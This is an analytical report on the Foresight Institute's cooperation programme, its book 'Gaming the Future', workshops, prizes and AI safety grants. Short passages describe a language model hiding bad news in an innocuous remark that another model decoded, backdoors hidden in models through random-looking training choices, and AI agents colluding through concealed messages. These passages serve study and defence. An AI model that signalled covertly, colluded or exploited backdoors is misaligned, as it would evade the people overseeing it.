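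The authors expect cryptocommerce to grow alongside existing law and slowly displace parts of it, a process they called genetic takeover in 2017. One of the seminars behind the book, Foresight Institute's *A Peaceful Transition into Cryptocommerce*, was about how the old and new systems might constrain each other in the meantime. The advantage of a slow transition is that people can compare the two. If a new institution fails to attract users, the old one may have done something useful that nobody had noticed, in which case the authors welcome the failure.

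### Secure operating systems

All of this runs on computers that attackers can break into. *5. Uphold Voluntarism*, the digital defence chapter of the LessWrong version, argues that attacks that now take experts will be automated and become available to amateurs. It adds that the United States could already do so much damage by hacking that getting better at it would bring almost no benefit, while its own society depends heavily on computers. The chapter therefore recommends moving effort from attack to defence.

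The authors still prefer seL4 as the foundation. It is an operating-system core backed by a mathematical proof. A core of this kind, called a microkernel, only decides which program may use which memory or device and which programs may communicate. It leaves everything else to separate programs, each with only the permissions it needs. On an ordinary computer, the user has to trust the maker of every program, or a company that vets them. With a microkernel, the user can run a stranger's program in a sealed compartment, and then has to trust only the core, the hardware and whoever set the permissions.

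A traditional objection to such designs was that they were slow, which matters if, as the authors had argued in 2017, hardly anyone will adopt a security mechanism that costs even 3% more. *It's Time for Secure OS* (Heiser, 2025) compares how many processor cycles three microkernels take for the same basic operation. seL4 takes 986, Fiasco.OC takes 2,717 and Google's Zircon takes 8,157. The hardware alone takes 790 cycles, so seL4 adds only 196. Gernot Heiser helped create seL4 and is hardly neutral, but the gap is large.

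Existing software is a harder problem for secure systems than speed, which probably isn't what holds them back. seL4 can run a copy of Linux, a widely used operating system, inside one compartment, but that copy still has any flaws it had before. seL4 only keeps the damage from spreading to other compartments.

Duettmann later drew on the book's security chapter in a post called *Part 1 direct help with AI info and computer security*. The post adds that even an AI with good goals is dangerous if somebody can steal it from an AI laboratory, and that preventing theft may be harder than it looks.

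### Policing dangerous technology without a world government

Secure software can't stop somebody from releasing a biological virus. Foresight Institute's *7. Defend Against Physical Threats* describes two ways civilisation could destroy itself. The first is that weapons become so cheap that a handful of people can kill everyone. A small laboratory may one day be able to make a deadly pathogen, and later the molecular weapons described in the 2017 paper.

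The second danger is the obvious remedy for the first, a world government strong enough to watch everybody. The most ruthless people would compete to run it, and others would try to blackmail whoever did. Robin Hanson adds that when one of many powers destroys itself, the others can take its place, but a world government that destroyed itself would destroy civilisation too. Rivals who saw such a government coming might also start a war to prevent it.

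The authors propose a "multipolar active shield", a more detailed version of the automated monitoring network in their 2017 paper. Sensors everywhere would collect encrypted data about dangerous technologies, and software would search it for agreed warning signs. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares such a search to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives without revealing what else is in the bag. If the software detected preparations for an attack, robots would intervene. Different parties would own different parts of the shield, so that if one part attacked somebody without cause, the rest could combine to stop it. The designs would be public, and all the major powers would switch the shield on at the same time.

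Some of the cryptography already exists. Face recognition systems can search encrypted images and report only whether a suspect is in them. The mutual checking is harder, because a monitor that secretly leaks private data leaves nothing for the others to notice, whereas a robot that attacks the wrong person does so in plain sight. The shield has to hide what it sees and prove that it isn't passing it on. *Gaming the Future* calls this a high bar and asks for more research money.

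The book's main precedent is discouraging. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on a surveillance system called ThinThread that kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. Gaming the Future acknowledges that the government rejected a more restrained option, and accepts that any power able to build the shield could also build one without the safeguards. It has no simple answer to this problem, or to the danger that one side will switch on its shield early.

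*Gaming the Future* offers the Peace of Westphalia as a historical model, counting it as a system that corrected itself for centuries. The Peace ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and named outside powers to defend the settlement against anyone who broke it. The book names these guarantors as Spain and France, but they were France and Sweden. In 1681 France seized the imperial city of Strasbourg. A shield made of mutually suspicious parts has to survive this kind of violation by one of its own parts, but the other powers did not manage to reverse the seizure.

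The chapter also proposes a modest first step, which is to equip every armed drone with a recorder, like a police body camera, and make the footage of any killing public after a delay. A delay of twenty years would be acceptable at first, with the hope of negotiating it down to five later.

### The conflict with spontaneous order

The proposed shield would put sensors in every laboratory and perhaps every home, with robots to enforce the rules. This conflicts with much of the rest of the book. The authors' ideal of a voluntary system is language, which nobody designed or runs. Markets come next, and governments are furthest from the ideal. The authors want people to make decisions at the smallest workable scale, and to replace bad institutions by competing with them.

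They admit to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". In the last chapter, *Iterate the Game*, they acknowledge that three of their proposals depart from the idea of spontaneous order: cryptocommerce, physical enforcement, and a system of property rights. The property rights would include a blockchain register of claims in outer space, set up before any government has a competing one. They wonder whether they are locking the future into their own designs, the mistake they warn against.

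Gaming the Future argues in its defence that nobody can avoid shaping the future. If the present generation does nothing, later ones inherit insecure computers, automated weapons and powers with a motive to strike first, and they may have no choices left. The framers of the US Constitution also imposed rules on people who had no say, and the results were good enough that later generations could improve on them. The book aims for the same, with rules good enough that future players gain more by keeping them than by trying to overthrow them.

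This is convincing for cryptocommerce, because people who dislike it can go on using banks and courts. It is much weaker for the shield, because nobody could decline to be monitored when the person who declined might be making the weapon. At best the shield is voluntary between the great powers that agree to deploy it, and the people living under them would have no veto like Bob's over the dam. At the Foresight Institute's introductory session on these ideas, an audience member said the discussion was very individualist and asked how democratic systems would fit in. The book's answer to that question is insufficient for the shield.

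The case for the shield depends heavily on whether pervasive automated surveillance is coming anyway. *Gaming the Future* argues that it is, and that without an effort like the one it proposes, the surveillance will have no internal controls. If so, a system in which rival powers check one another is better than one with a single owner. But if such surveillance is not already on its way, building the shield could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

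*Gaming the Future* also leaves the meaning of "voluntary" to negotiation, so that whatever rights people agree on will define it. The book treats consent over one's own body as settled and nearly everything else as open. The strongest negotiators would then have the most influence over what counts as force, and the book has no separate standard for judging whether they have gone too far.

### AIs as new players

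The authors turn to AI only after these defences, in Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*. They see two dangers in an AGI that could take over the world. One is that it would have the wrong goals. The other is that a nuclear power could conclude that a rival is about to build such a system and attack first. That could happen even if the system were impossible, as long as people believed it was possible.

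*Gaming the Future* favours many specialised AIs, none of them large compared with the rest of the world. Its two models for this are seL4 and the US Constitution, which both give each part only the power it needs for its job and don't rely on the parts having good intentions. The book argues that avoiding the worst outcomes is a more realistic aim than designing the best one.

For dealings between a person and an AI, they list six techniques that people already use with employees and contractors: choose carefully whom to ask, inspect how they work, limit what they can do, explain the request, reward cooperation, and monitor the results. Each has gaps that another can fill. Limits on access, for example, do nothing about misuse of the access an agent needs, so monitoring and rewards have to cover that. Some of these techniques will probably get weaker. People are fairly bad at hiding their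 motives, and shame holds many of them back, but an AI may have neither limitation. The chapter describes an experiment in which a language model hid bad news about Microsoft in a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second model understood the hint. (That passage seems to be a later addition to the Substack text.)

AIs might also be better than people at keeping promises. Alice and Bob could each have an agent whose code the other can read, so each could check in advance what the other's agent would do. Alice's agent would hand over her part of a project as soon as Bob's part arrived, and Bob's would do the same. *Gaming the Future* cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues which suggests that such agents might cooperate where self-interested parties normally wouldn't. But if AIs can make binding promises to one another and people can't, AIs may prefer to deal with each other rather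 than with people.

The boldest claim in *Gaming the Future* is that people needn't worry about what AIs want, as long as AIs can get it only through voluntary dealings. A desire for more resources is harmless in a trader who has to pay for them. This follows if the defences hold against every AI and every group of AIs acting together. If they fail, what AIs want matters again, and the book has little about that problem. The argument also assumes that powerful AIs would still find it worthwhile to trade with people.

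The last chapter of *Gaming the Future* considers where the system leads if it works. Hanson calculates that if income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Growth has to stop, and if some groups keep multiplying, most of their descendants will live near subsistence. *Gaming the Future* replies that subsistence need not mean suffering, because either the most efficient work requires no mind and nobody suffers, or it requires one and unhappy minds have no advantage at knowledge work. The first possibility leaves unanswered the worry Hanson had raised at the 2019 meeting, that competition might eliminate consciousness. The authors expect large pockets of wealth to survive, possibly far bigger than today's whole world, even if most of the universe lived differently.

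### The LessWrong version

Duettmann began posting an updated and, in Duettmann's words, "much simplified" version of the book on LessWrong in October 2024. It has a preface and seven chapters, and the move to cryptocommerce no longer has its own chapter. By then Foresight was funding AI safety research, and Duettmann offered the series partly as background to those grants and partly because it covered many of the themes of d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme to speed up defensive, decentralised technology.

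The new version makes more cautious claims about technology. Foresight Institute's original summary, *2. Overview*, says that blockchains make institutions incorruptible, that smart contracts democratise the right to make contracts, and that seL4 is an excellent example of a provably secure system. In the summary of the new version that Foresight Institute's Duettmann posted, smart contracts only "might" democratise that right, and the statements about blockchains and seL4 are gone. Biotechnology "might" give people healthier lives, where the original had "will". *2. Overview* conceded that the long decline in violence had not been perfect, and Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, adds "especially more recently".

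In the new last chapter, the admission about departing from spontaneous order now covers only physical enforcement, and the remark about cryptocommerce and property rights is gone. According to a new passage, philosophy can't settle what counts as voluntary, so people have to agree on thresholds, such as 18 as the age of adult consent, that are simple enough to last even if they are sometimes wrong. This is more candid than the original, and it makes the standard for voluntariness look even more like a convention.

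The series drew only about a dozen comments in its first year. The most enthusiastic was from Nathan Helm-Burger, who had read the whole series and thought voluntary contracts with decentralised enforcement might be the best way out of the races that humanity seems stuck in. Helm-Burger's main doubt was whether the system could be adopted fast enough, since a huge number of very different people would have to agree to it, perhaps on a short deadline. Helm-Burger suggested having language models explain the contracts to each person individually. Another reader replied that they were already building a "negotiable society of digital twins" based on the book, at an organisation called Kwaai.

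## 2020 to 2024: seminars, fellowships, prizes and workshops on cryptography and AI

In 2021, while Peterson, Miller and Duettmann were drafting *Gaming the Future*, Foresight started a seminar group for the book. Most members worked on computer science and digital commerce, and they met by video call. Foresight planned one meeting a month, with talks based on chapters of the draft, but held many more. It summarised 30 talks and panels in its report on the first year.

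The seminars ranged from the economist Vernon Smith on how prices form in markets to Robin Hanson on alien civilisations, and only a handful were mainly about AI. Foresight also ran a "bountied brainstorm", in which participants posted questions, answered one another's and voted on the answers. It paid for each contribution and for the best answers. One question was what it would take to secure civilisation's computers.

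Some speakers had practical experience with ideas that ended up in the book. Alex Tabarrok reported an experiment on crowdfunding contracts that pay a bonus to people who pledged if the campaign fails. The bonuses raised the success rate by 20 to 50%, enough to pay for themselves. Richard Craib described an attack on Numerai, a hedge fund that publishes disguised financial data and pays outsiders for good predictions. The attackers opened thousands of accounts and submitted random predictions. If a thousand accounts each guess ten coin flips, on average about one will get all ten right and appear skilled. Numerai responded by having forecasters put up cryptocurrency, which they can lose if their model does badly.

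Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto gave probably the most useful warning, arguing that AI builders need to supply something like human norms as well as incentives. Real contracts are full of words like "reasonable" and work because people fill in the gaps, although economists once hoped to write complete contracts that covered everything that could happen. A removal worker will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because the worker can imagine what others would think of someone who knocked it over. An AI system trained to maximise a written reward has no such sense. Smart contracts have the same gap, since they enforce only what somebody thought to write down.

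Not all the speakers shared the group's worries. Peter Norvig, then at Google, said that robots taking over the world was not a critical problem. He was more concerned about unintended effects, such as cheap surveillance for totalitarian governments.

### The fellowship

Since 2017, Foresight has run a one-year fellowship for people early in their careers. Fellows keep their existing jobs, according to an early description by Foresight. The *Foresight Fellowship* page lists introductions to senior scientists and funders, and paid travel to one technical workshop and one Vision Weekend, Foresight's general conference. For the second year's class, the Foresight Institute (2018) judged applicants on technical ability, originality, experience and potential impact.

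The fellowship wasn't designed for AI safety. The first class had ten fellows, and the three that the Foresight Institute profiled together worked on ageing, molecular machines and mind uploading. One of them, Cosmo Mielke, founded a non-profit project that studies ageing using health data people collect about themselves.

By 2022 the fellowship overlapped more with the cooperation programme. According to Foresight Institute's *2022 Group launch*, the fellows who spoke at that year's opening seminar included David Manheim, whose paper on failures among multiple AIs had appeared in the 2019 collection, and Jamie Joyce, founder of the Society Library, a non-profit that builds databases of public arguments. Joyce presented one of the winning proposals at the 2023 workshop, and Joshua Tan, another fellow, spoke at the 2024 workshop about publicly funded AI models. The fellowship's contribution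 is hard to judge, because Joyce and Tan were continuing work they would probably have done anyway.

### The Norm Hardy Prize

Foresight awards an annual $10,000 prize for work that helps people use computers securely. It launched the prize together with its AI safety grants, with sponsorship from Agoric and Protocol Labs, according to the institute's *Foresight AI Safety Grant & Computer Security Prize Launch*.

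Norm Hardy was a computer scientist who built an early operating system based on capabilities and identified a flaw called the confused deputy. For example, a printing service may have permission to write to its own billing log. A customer without access to the log asks the service to save a document under the log's name. The service has access, so it overwrites the log. With capabilities, the customer would have to give the service a reference to the log, and couldn't, because they don't have one.

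A capability system still depends on people granting sensible permissions. In *Norm Hardy Prize for usable security*, Miller describes the goal as interfaces where the easy way to do something is also the secure way. The rules on the Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* page favour working prototypes and exclude user studies that only evaluate existing systems.

The 2023 winner was Covid Watch, a volunteer group that designed a way to warn people of exposure to COVID-19 without tracking them. Phones exchange random-looking codes with nearby phones and store the ones they receive. Somebody who tests positive can publish the codes their phone recently sent. Other phones download the published codes and compare them with the ones they have stored, so there is no central database of who met whom. Covid Watch shared its design with Apple in March 2020, and the next month Apple and Google announced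 a decentralised system that about 100 million people used. Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2023* doesn't establish how much of that system came from Covid Watch.

Alisa Frik, Serge Egelman, Conor Gilsenan and Eyal Peer won in 2024 for experiments on getting people to change stolen passwords. According to the Foresight Institute's (2024) summary of their paper, letting people postpone the change considerably increased the share willing to make it eventually, without reducing the share who made it at once. Most people who promised to change their password later did so. Matching the prompt to a person's way of making decisions made it up to four times as effective.

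The 2025 prize went to Pardis Emami-Naeini, Lorrie Faith Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal for a smart home device security label covering matters such as software updates and data handling. Their work informed the US Cyber Trust Mark, a government labelling scheme, according to Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2025*.

These results are useful, but the 2024 and 2025 winners mostly help people manage with the insecure systems they already have. Foresight says in its description of the prize that no interface can make an insecure system secure. Covid Watch is closest to the programme's ideas, because its design keeps sensitive data away from any central party.

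### How the workshops ran

From 2022 Foresight also brought cryptographers, security engineers and AI researchers together in person. Miller hosted the first workshop, the *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop*, in San Francisco. Participants included Gernot Heiser, who helped create seL4, and people from the identity project Worldcoin and from In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. No proposals from this workshop can be found.

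The next workshop was at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on 10 and 11 July 2023, with sixty people invited. The first day was mostly short talks. Jan Leike of OpenAI presented the company's plan to build an automated alignment researcher and asked the audience to look for flaws in it. Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford showed that someone training a model can hide a back door in it by making choices that look random. For example, anyone who knows the secret can then slightly alter a loan application so that the model approves it.

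Participants then formed working groups around problems from the talks. The Foresight Institute scheduled an hour for this, two hours of group work the next morning, and two hours of presentations after lunch. The proposals are therefore early sketches and shouldn't be judged as finished research plans.

Seven groups presented, and the attendees voted for the most promising. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023), in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, list three winners:

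- Software that extracts claims and evidence from texts, podcasts and videos, and maps how the arguments fit together. It would leave out probabilities at first and gather the relevant context before judging whether a claim is true.
- Personal AI assistants that keep their users' data private.
- Ways to prevent collusion, which means AI agents cooperating against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties.

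The other groups worked on local governance, digital identity, positive visions of AI, and how to define boundaries between agents so that machines could respect them.

About sixty people came to the 2024 workshop, held on 14 and 15 May at the top of San Francisco's Salesforce Tower. It followed the same pattern, with talks and then seven working groups. By then Foresight had been giving AI safety grants for almost a year, and several grantees took part.

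### Testing a model without seeing it

One of the 2024 groups wanted outsiders to be able to test an AI model without access to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies won't share the weights because anyone who has them can run the model. Testers may also want to keep their questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass.

The group proposed secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate something together while each keeps its inputs hidden. The summary in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) leaves out the mathematics, but a standard method works as follows. Running a model mostly means multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. For example, one weight might be 7 and one number from the test might be 5.

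1. The company splits its 7 into two random pieces that add up to 7, keeps one and sends the other to the tester's computer. The tester does the same with the 5.
2. A helper program picks two random numbers, say 6 and 3, and multiplies them to get 18. It splits all three numbers between the two computers, so neither computer knows any of them.
3. The computers subtract their pieces of the 6 from their pieces of the 7, and their pieces of the 3 from their pieces of the 5. They exchange the results and learn two differences, 7 − 6 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2. The 1 tells the tester nothing about the weight, because the tester doesn't know which number the computers subtracted from it. The 2 tells the company nothing about the test, for the same reason.
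4. The answer is 18 + (1 × 3) + (2 × 6) + (1 × 2) = 35, which is indeed 7 × 5. Each computer can work out its share of this sum from the pieces it holds.

The computers leave the 35 in pieces too and carry on with the next calculation. They put pieces together only at the end, to get the test score. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the size of a number can't give anything away.)

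The main drawback is speed. Each multiplication uses up fresh random numbers and needs some communication, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every word it writes. A company could also submit a well-behaved model for the test and sell a different one. A zero-knowledge proof could help by showing that an answer came from the tested weights without revealing them. At one of the 2021 seminars, Zooko Wilcox described proofs that check other proofs, so that a chain of them can cover an arbitrarily long calculation. But producing such proofs for a large model also takes a lot of computation.

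The group wanted a public-private platform, funded by bonds and a tax on data, to run these tests. Data owners could use it to find out how much their data would improve a model before they agreed to sell it.

Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, presented a much simpler way to prevent theft of the weights, which is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A large model takes up terabytes, and a small part of it is of little use to a thief. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. Normal work could continue because it doesn't require sending out that much data. The limit applies only to the network, so it wouldn't stop an employee who walked out with a disk.

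### Learning from private data

Dmitrii Usynin of Imperial College London, a member of the group that wanted to test hidden models, gave a talk on how to train a model on data whose owners won't share it. With federated learning, several hospitals could train a model to read scans without pooling them. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central computer averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out again.

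The method is still vulnerable, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a patient's data from the changes. Usynin therefore recommended combining it with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. Differential privacy guarantees that including any one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a number the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1. A result that had a 10% chance without your record would have at most about an 11% chance with it, so someone who sees the result learns very little about you. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

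The 2023 group on personal assistants considered the same technique. It compared training a new model with differential privacy to adapting an existing one on the user's device. Adapting a model is much cheaper and keeps the raw data on that device, but the adapted model may still reveal personal details to anyone who gets hold of it.

### Identities for AI agents

Jeremiah Wagstaff of Humaic Labs assumed that both well-behaved and dangerous AGI would arrive soon, and asked how people and the well-behaved AIs could defend themselves together. He proposed that developers first train AIs on written principles, including respect for the autonomy of people and other AIs, with a second AI judging their answers. The AIs and people would then find one another through a registry of identities, preferably on a public blockchain.

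Such registries usually use pairs of matching keys. An agent keeps one key secret and publishes the other in the registry, perhaps with signed statements about who built the agent or which tests it has passed. When a second agent wants to deal with the first, it sends a random number. The first agent signs the number with its secret key, and the second checks the signature against the published key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

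This identifies the agent on the other end, but somebody still has to judge whether it is trustworthy, and whoever does so becomes a powerful central authority in a system meant to avoid one. A dangerous AI could also register thousands of identities, as the attackers at Numerai did. Requiring a deposit for each identity would deter poor attackers, but a rich one might simply pay.

The 2023 group on digital identity suggested checking whether a message is authorised instead of whether it comes from a human or an AI. This approach is close to Miller's object capabilities. It avoids having to judge anyone's character but, like them, it doesn't stop an authorised agent from misusing its access.

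### Preventing collusion

Collusion threatens the programme's central idea, because AIs can't keep one another in check if they secretly work together. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation spoke to the 2023 group about this problem. Agents might hide messages in ordinary-looking text or encrypt them. The group suspected that private channels and lasting identities make collusion easier, since agents that will meet again can reward each other later.

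It proposed first cataloguing the ways agents could collude, then running simulations to find which rules make collusion more likely, and then testing countermeasures. These included giving agents more varied goals, regularly replacing some of them, and adding agents that supervise the others.

The group acknowledged that tools for detecting collusion could be used for surveillance, and that the countermeasures might prevent cooperation people want. Lasting identities are the hardest case because they help agents collude but also let an agent build a reputation, which *Gaming the Future* relies on for trade between strangers. Wagstaff's registry would make identities more permanent.

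### What participants disagreed about

Duettmann and colleagues noted "significant nuanced disagreement" at the 2023 workshop about matters such as which AI safety work to prioritise and fund. Speakers at a panel in France, later published as Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend France*, debated a more specific question, whether developers should release powerful AI models openly. Open release lets the public improve the models and build defences against harmful ones, but it also gives a dangerous technology to a very large number of developers. The published summary doesn't attribute the arguments to individual speakers, who included Hammond and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The question is especially awkward for Foresight, because a world with many capable AIs needs wide access to the technology, which also adds to the danger from small groups that *Gaming the Future* warns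 about.

In 2024 participants disagreed about what governments should regulate. Marta Belcher of the Filecoin Foundation wanted rules for how people use AI. A working group on misuse similarly preferred existing regulations and bans on specific harmful uses to limits on what models can do. Anthony Aguirre thought governments should control the hardware, because few companies can make it and software spreads too easily. He compared this to iPhones, which owners can disable remotely after a theft.

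Another group went further towards central control, proposing that the riskiest models be confined to a single high-security international facility modelled on CERN. An international body would monitor medium-risk models, and national governments would handle the rest. This may well be sensible, but it would put the most powerful AI in one place. Whoever controlled the facility or Aguirre's off switches would have the kind of power that Foresight wants nobody to have, so Foresight evidently didn't select participants for agreement with its views.

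Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the institute doubted researchers would solve alignment before AGI arrived, and wanted regulation to buy time. Thiergart expected a multipolar world to have more varied defences and perhaps faster innovation, but to risk an arms race. A year earlier, Leike had been optimistic that a focused effort could solve alignment.

Richard Ngo's talk on what alignment should aim for when there are many agents was probably the closest to Foresight's main question. But the workshop's report prints the summary of a different talk, on deepfakes, under his name.

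### What came of the proposals

Foresight told 2023 workshop participants about its AI safety grants before the official launch and encouraged them to apply with the projects they had just worked on. Three of the eleven grantees in the 2024 workshop report had attended in 2023: Christopher Lakin, Keenan Pepper and David Bloomin.

Lakin's grant is the closest match to a group proposal. It paid for a workshop on defining boundaries mathematically, which brought 13 researchers to Austin in February 2024. One of the 2023 groups had worked on the same subject, but Foresight doesn't say that the grant resulted from that group's work. Pepper had proposed in a 2023 talk to study AI agents that are part of the environment they act in, and so could tamper with their own workings. Pepper's grant was for experiments on such agents in simple simulated worlds.

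None of the three proposals that won the vote appears on that list of grants. Joyce's group was extending the Society Library's existing work. Later in 2023, Hammond gave a talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2023), about a forthcoming report on the dangers of many interacting AIs, but the talk's abstract doesn't mention Foresight's workshop. No later project or grant can be traced to the 2024 groups, including the one that wanted to test models without seeing them.

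## 2023 to 2025: how the AI safety grants were designed, funded and awarded

Foresight launched its AI safety grants in August 2023, a month after the workshop whose participants it had encouraged to apply. Foresight Institute expected to give $1–1.2 million a year in three areas that it considered potentially under-explored:

- Neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation, which means software that reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed scan of it. Foresight hoped that software based on human brains would share human values.
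- Computer security and cryptography, both to protect AI systems and to help AI developers make agreements they can verify.
- Simulations and game theory about how many AIs could deal with one another safely, without colluding.

The security and multi-agent areas came directly from *Gaming the Future* and the workshops. Neurotechnology departed more from Foresight's earlier work, although Foresight had supported a mind uploading researcher in its first fellowship class. Foresight also offered to pay for studies of whether each area was worth funding.

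In November 2024, Foresight Institute added a fourth area, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting, and raised the budget to $1.5–2 million a year. It also replaced rolling applications with quarterly deadlines. Within months the budget had risen again, to $4.5–5.5 million, according to Foresight's *Request for Proposals* (2025). In spring 2025 Foresight narrowed the four areas to twelve topics, such as AI systems that help people negotiate. It advised applicants not to propose anything else, because general proposals would face a far higher standard. The budget was the same in *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a listing for the September 2025 deadline.

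### What Foresight actually paid

Tax filings are the best check on these announcements. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes the filings of American non-profits, has the institute's 2024 filing, which also gives the total for 2023.

| Year | Announced budget per year | Grants paid, all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1–1.2 million, from August | $856,909 |
| 2024 | $1–1.2 million; $1.5–2 million from November | $1,468,345 |
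| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | No figure found |

The 2024 payments roughly match what Foresight had announced. Their total is an upper limit on AI safety grants, because the filing covers all of Foresight's grants, including $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints for general purposes. But the AI safety programme cost $1.52 million that year, close to the total for grants, so grantees probably received most of the programme's money.

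According to *Fund the science and technology of the future*, a Foresight Institute page for donors, the institute has awarded $2–5 million a year in AI safety grants since August 2023. But its filings show that it paid less than $2 million in grants of all kinds in each of 2023 and 2024. Foresight may be counting instalments that it had promised but not yet paid, which would explain some of the gap. The page also lists longevity, nanotechnology and space among the areas the grants can support, but this does not explain the gap, because the totals in the filings include any grants in those fields.

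The budget for 2025 is harder to check. Foresight Institute (2025) reported funding 40 projects that year, without giving a total or saying how many were about AI safety. In 2024 its research grants to American organisations averaged about $83,000, and 40 grants of that size would cost $3.3 million. To reach $4.5 million, the average would have had to be about $113,000, which is possible because some grants exceeded $300,000. However, Foresight Institute ended 2024 with only $1.42 million that donors had set aside for AI safety, so it would have needed large new gifts or much of its general reserves to spend that much.

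### The first round

The Foresight Institute gave its most detailed figures in an appeal for more money on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise funds. It reported that it had funded 10 projects for a total of $440,000, about 18% of the $2.4 million it thought they could have used well. It had also turned down 12 applications that it considered worthy of support. Together, these had asked for $890,000 on their smaller budgets or $3.1 million on their larger ones.

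Paying for all 22 projects in full would therefore have cost about $3.3–5.5 million. The budget Foresight announced in 2025 is near the top of this range, so it might have been enough for a round like the first, provided the money arrived. These estimates may be too high, because Foresight was raising funds and applicants have an obvious reason to ask for plenty. Foresight didn't say how many applications it received in total, so the figures don't show how selective it was.

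Foresight could have fully funded about two average projects with the $440,000. Spreading it over ten let Foresight try more ideas, which makes sense when nobody knows which will work. But a researcher with a fifth of the necessary money has to shrink the project or spend time looking for the rest. If the project then disappoints, it is hard to tell whether the idea was bad or the grant was too small.

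In the appeal, Foresight asked for $1 million, which it expected to be able to distribute without much extra overhead, and said it would accept anything from $5,000 to $3 million. It is unclear how much the appeal raised. Foresight planned to spend 80% of the money on grants and 20% on running the programme, including evaluating its impact. Under the rules published in 2025, grantees could spend up to 10% of their direct research costs on overheads. If both provisions applied to a gift of $100,000, Foresight would keep $20,000, and a grantee who claimed the full overhead would have about $72,700 left for direct research costs.

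The Manifund appeal also names two ways the programme might fail:

- Most of the projects might turn out worse than expected, or run into obstacles and miss their milestones.
- The chosen areas might not matter much for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would do little good.

The second is more serious because the programme could fail this way without anyone noticing. A team could deliver the promised tool on time, with nothing wrong in its progress reports, and AI might still be no safer. In the appeal, the sentence explaining what Foresight would do in this case is unfinished. The offer to fund studies of why an area might be a poor choice was a sensible precaution, but people who apply to a neurotechnology programme are unlikely to want to argue against neurotechnology.

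### Who paid for it

A recurring donation of about $1 million a year supported the programme at first. Foresight didn't name the donor in its appeal, and the public version of its tax filing omits donors' names, as is normal for American charities.

The largest known gifts came in 2024, when donors gave Foresight $4.49 million in cryptocurrency for "AI Safety & Endowment", nearly half of its revenue that year. Almost all of this is listed in the tax filing as one contribution. At the end of the year, an endowment for brain emulation held $2.03 million, so a large part of the money may have gone there rather than to the AI safety grants.

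Foresight as a whole depends heavily on large donors. According to the filing, it received $15.2 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024, of which $6.6 million was the part of each large donor's gifts above 2% of total support. Such dependence is common among small non-profits, but it could give a few people a lot of influence over a programme meant to prevent concentrations of power. It also makes the annual budgets less dependable, because one donor's decision could change them.

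Some of Foresight's other funders are publicly known, but their gifts were not specifically for these grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, lists general support for Foresight from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, of $51,000 in its 2024 round and $175,000 in 2025. The amounts it recommended in 2026 included $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

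The Future of Life Institute announced a $1 million grant to Foresight in July 2023, just before the AI safety programme opened. The grant's description is about Existential Hope, Foresight's project on positive visions of the future, rather than the AI safety programme. In October the funder announced another $290,000, for Existential Hope and for Foresight's maps of how technologies might develop.

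### How Foresight chose projects

Applicants submitted a project plan, a budget and references. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), Foresight first checked in-house whether the proposal fitted the four areas. It calls this step "peer review", though the term usually means review by outside experts. Proposals that passed went to technical advisers, and Foresight might then invite the applicant to a 15-minute interview. It handled technical questions by email.

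Earlier in the year, the rules had required at least three advisers to assess each proposal that passed the first check, and every such applicant was to get an interview. The later version drops the minimum number of advisers and makes the interview optional. Foresight didn't explain the change, but it was probably short of time, as it was getting too many applications to give most applicants feedback. The new rules guaranteed less outside scrutiny of a programme with a much bigger budget. Neither version names the advisers or makes clear who takes the final decision.

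Foresight judged proposals on five criteria:

1. How much the project could reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.
2. Whether it could make real progress before AGI arrives, with concrete results in one to three years.
3. How well it fitted the four areas.
4. Whether the team had the skills and resources to do the work.
5. Whether it was a high-risk project with a potentially large reward.

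Foresight didn't publish weights for these criteria, and some of them conflict. A security team adapting a tool it has already built can promise results within a year but takes little risk, while a brain emulation project takes a large risk and may have little to show after three years. The last criterion also affects how to interpret Foresight's first type of failure. If the programme backs long shots, most of its projects will probably miss their goals, but it can still succeed if a few do very well. A high success rate might mean that Foresight had been too cautious.

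Foresight promised decisions 8 to 12 weeks after each deadline. An applicant who missed the March 2025 deadline by a day would have had to wait for the next one, at the end of June, and then possibly until late September for an answer. This is slow for a programme based on the belief that AGI may arrive soon, and Foresight had originally promised a fast process with little friction. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports AI safety work, had a median response time of 29 days, according to Bergal (2023).

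Successful applicants had to provide an itemised budget, an agreed plan and, where relevant, documents about their organisation. They also had to disclose any connections to Foresight, which was useful because Foresight had found several of its early grantees through its own workshops. According to its 2024 tax filing, Foresight made no grants to related persons (insiders such as its directors).

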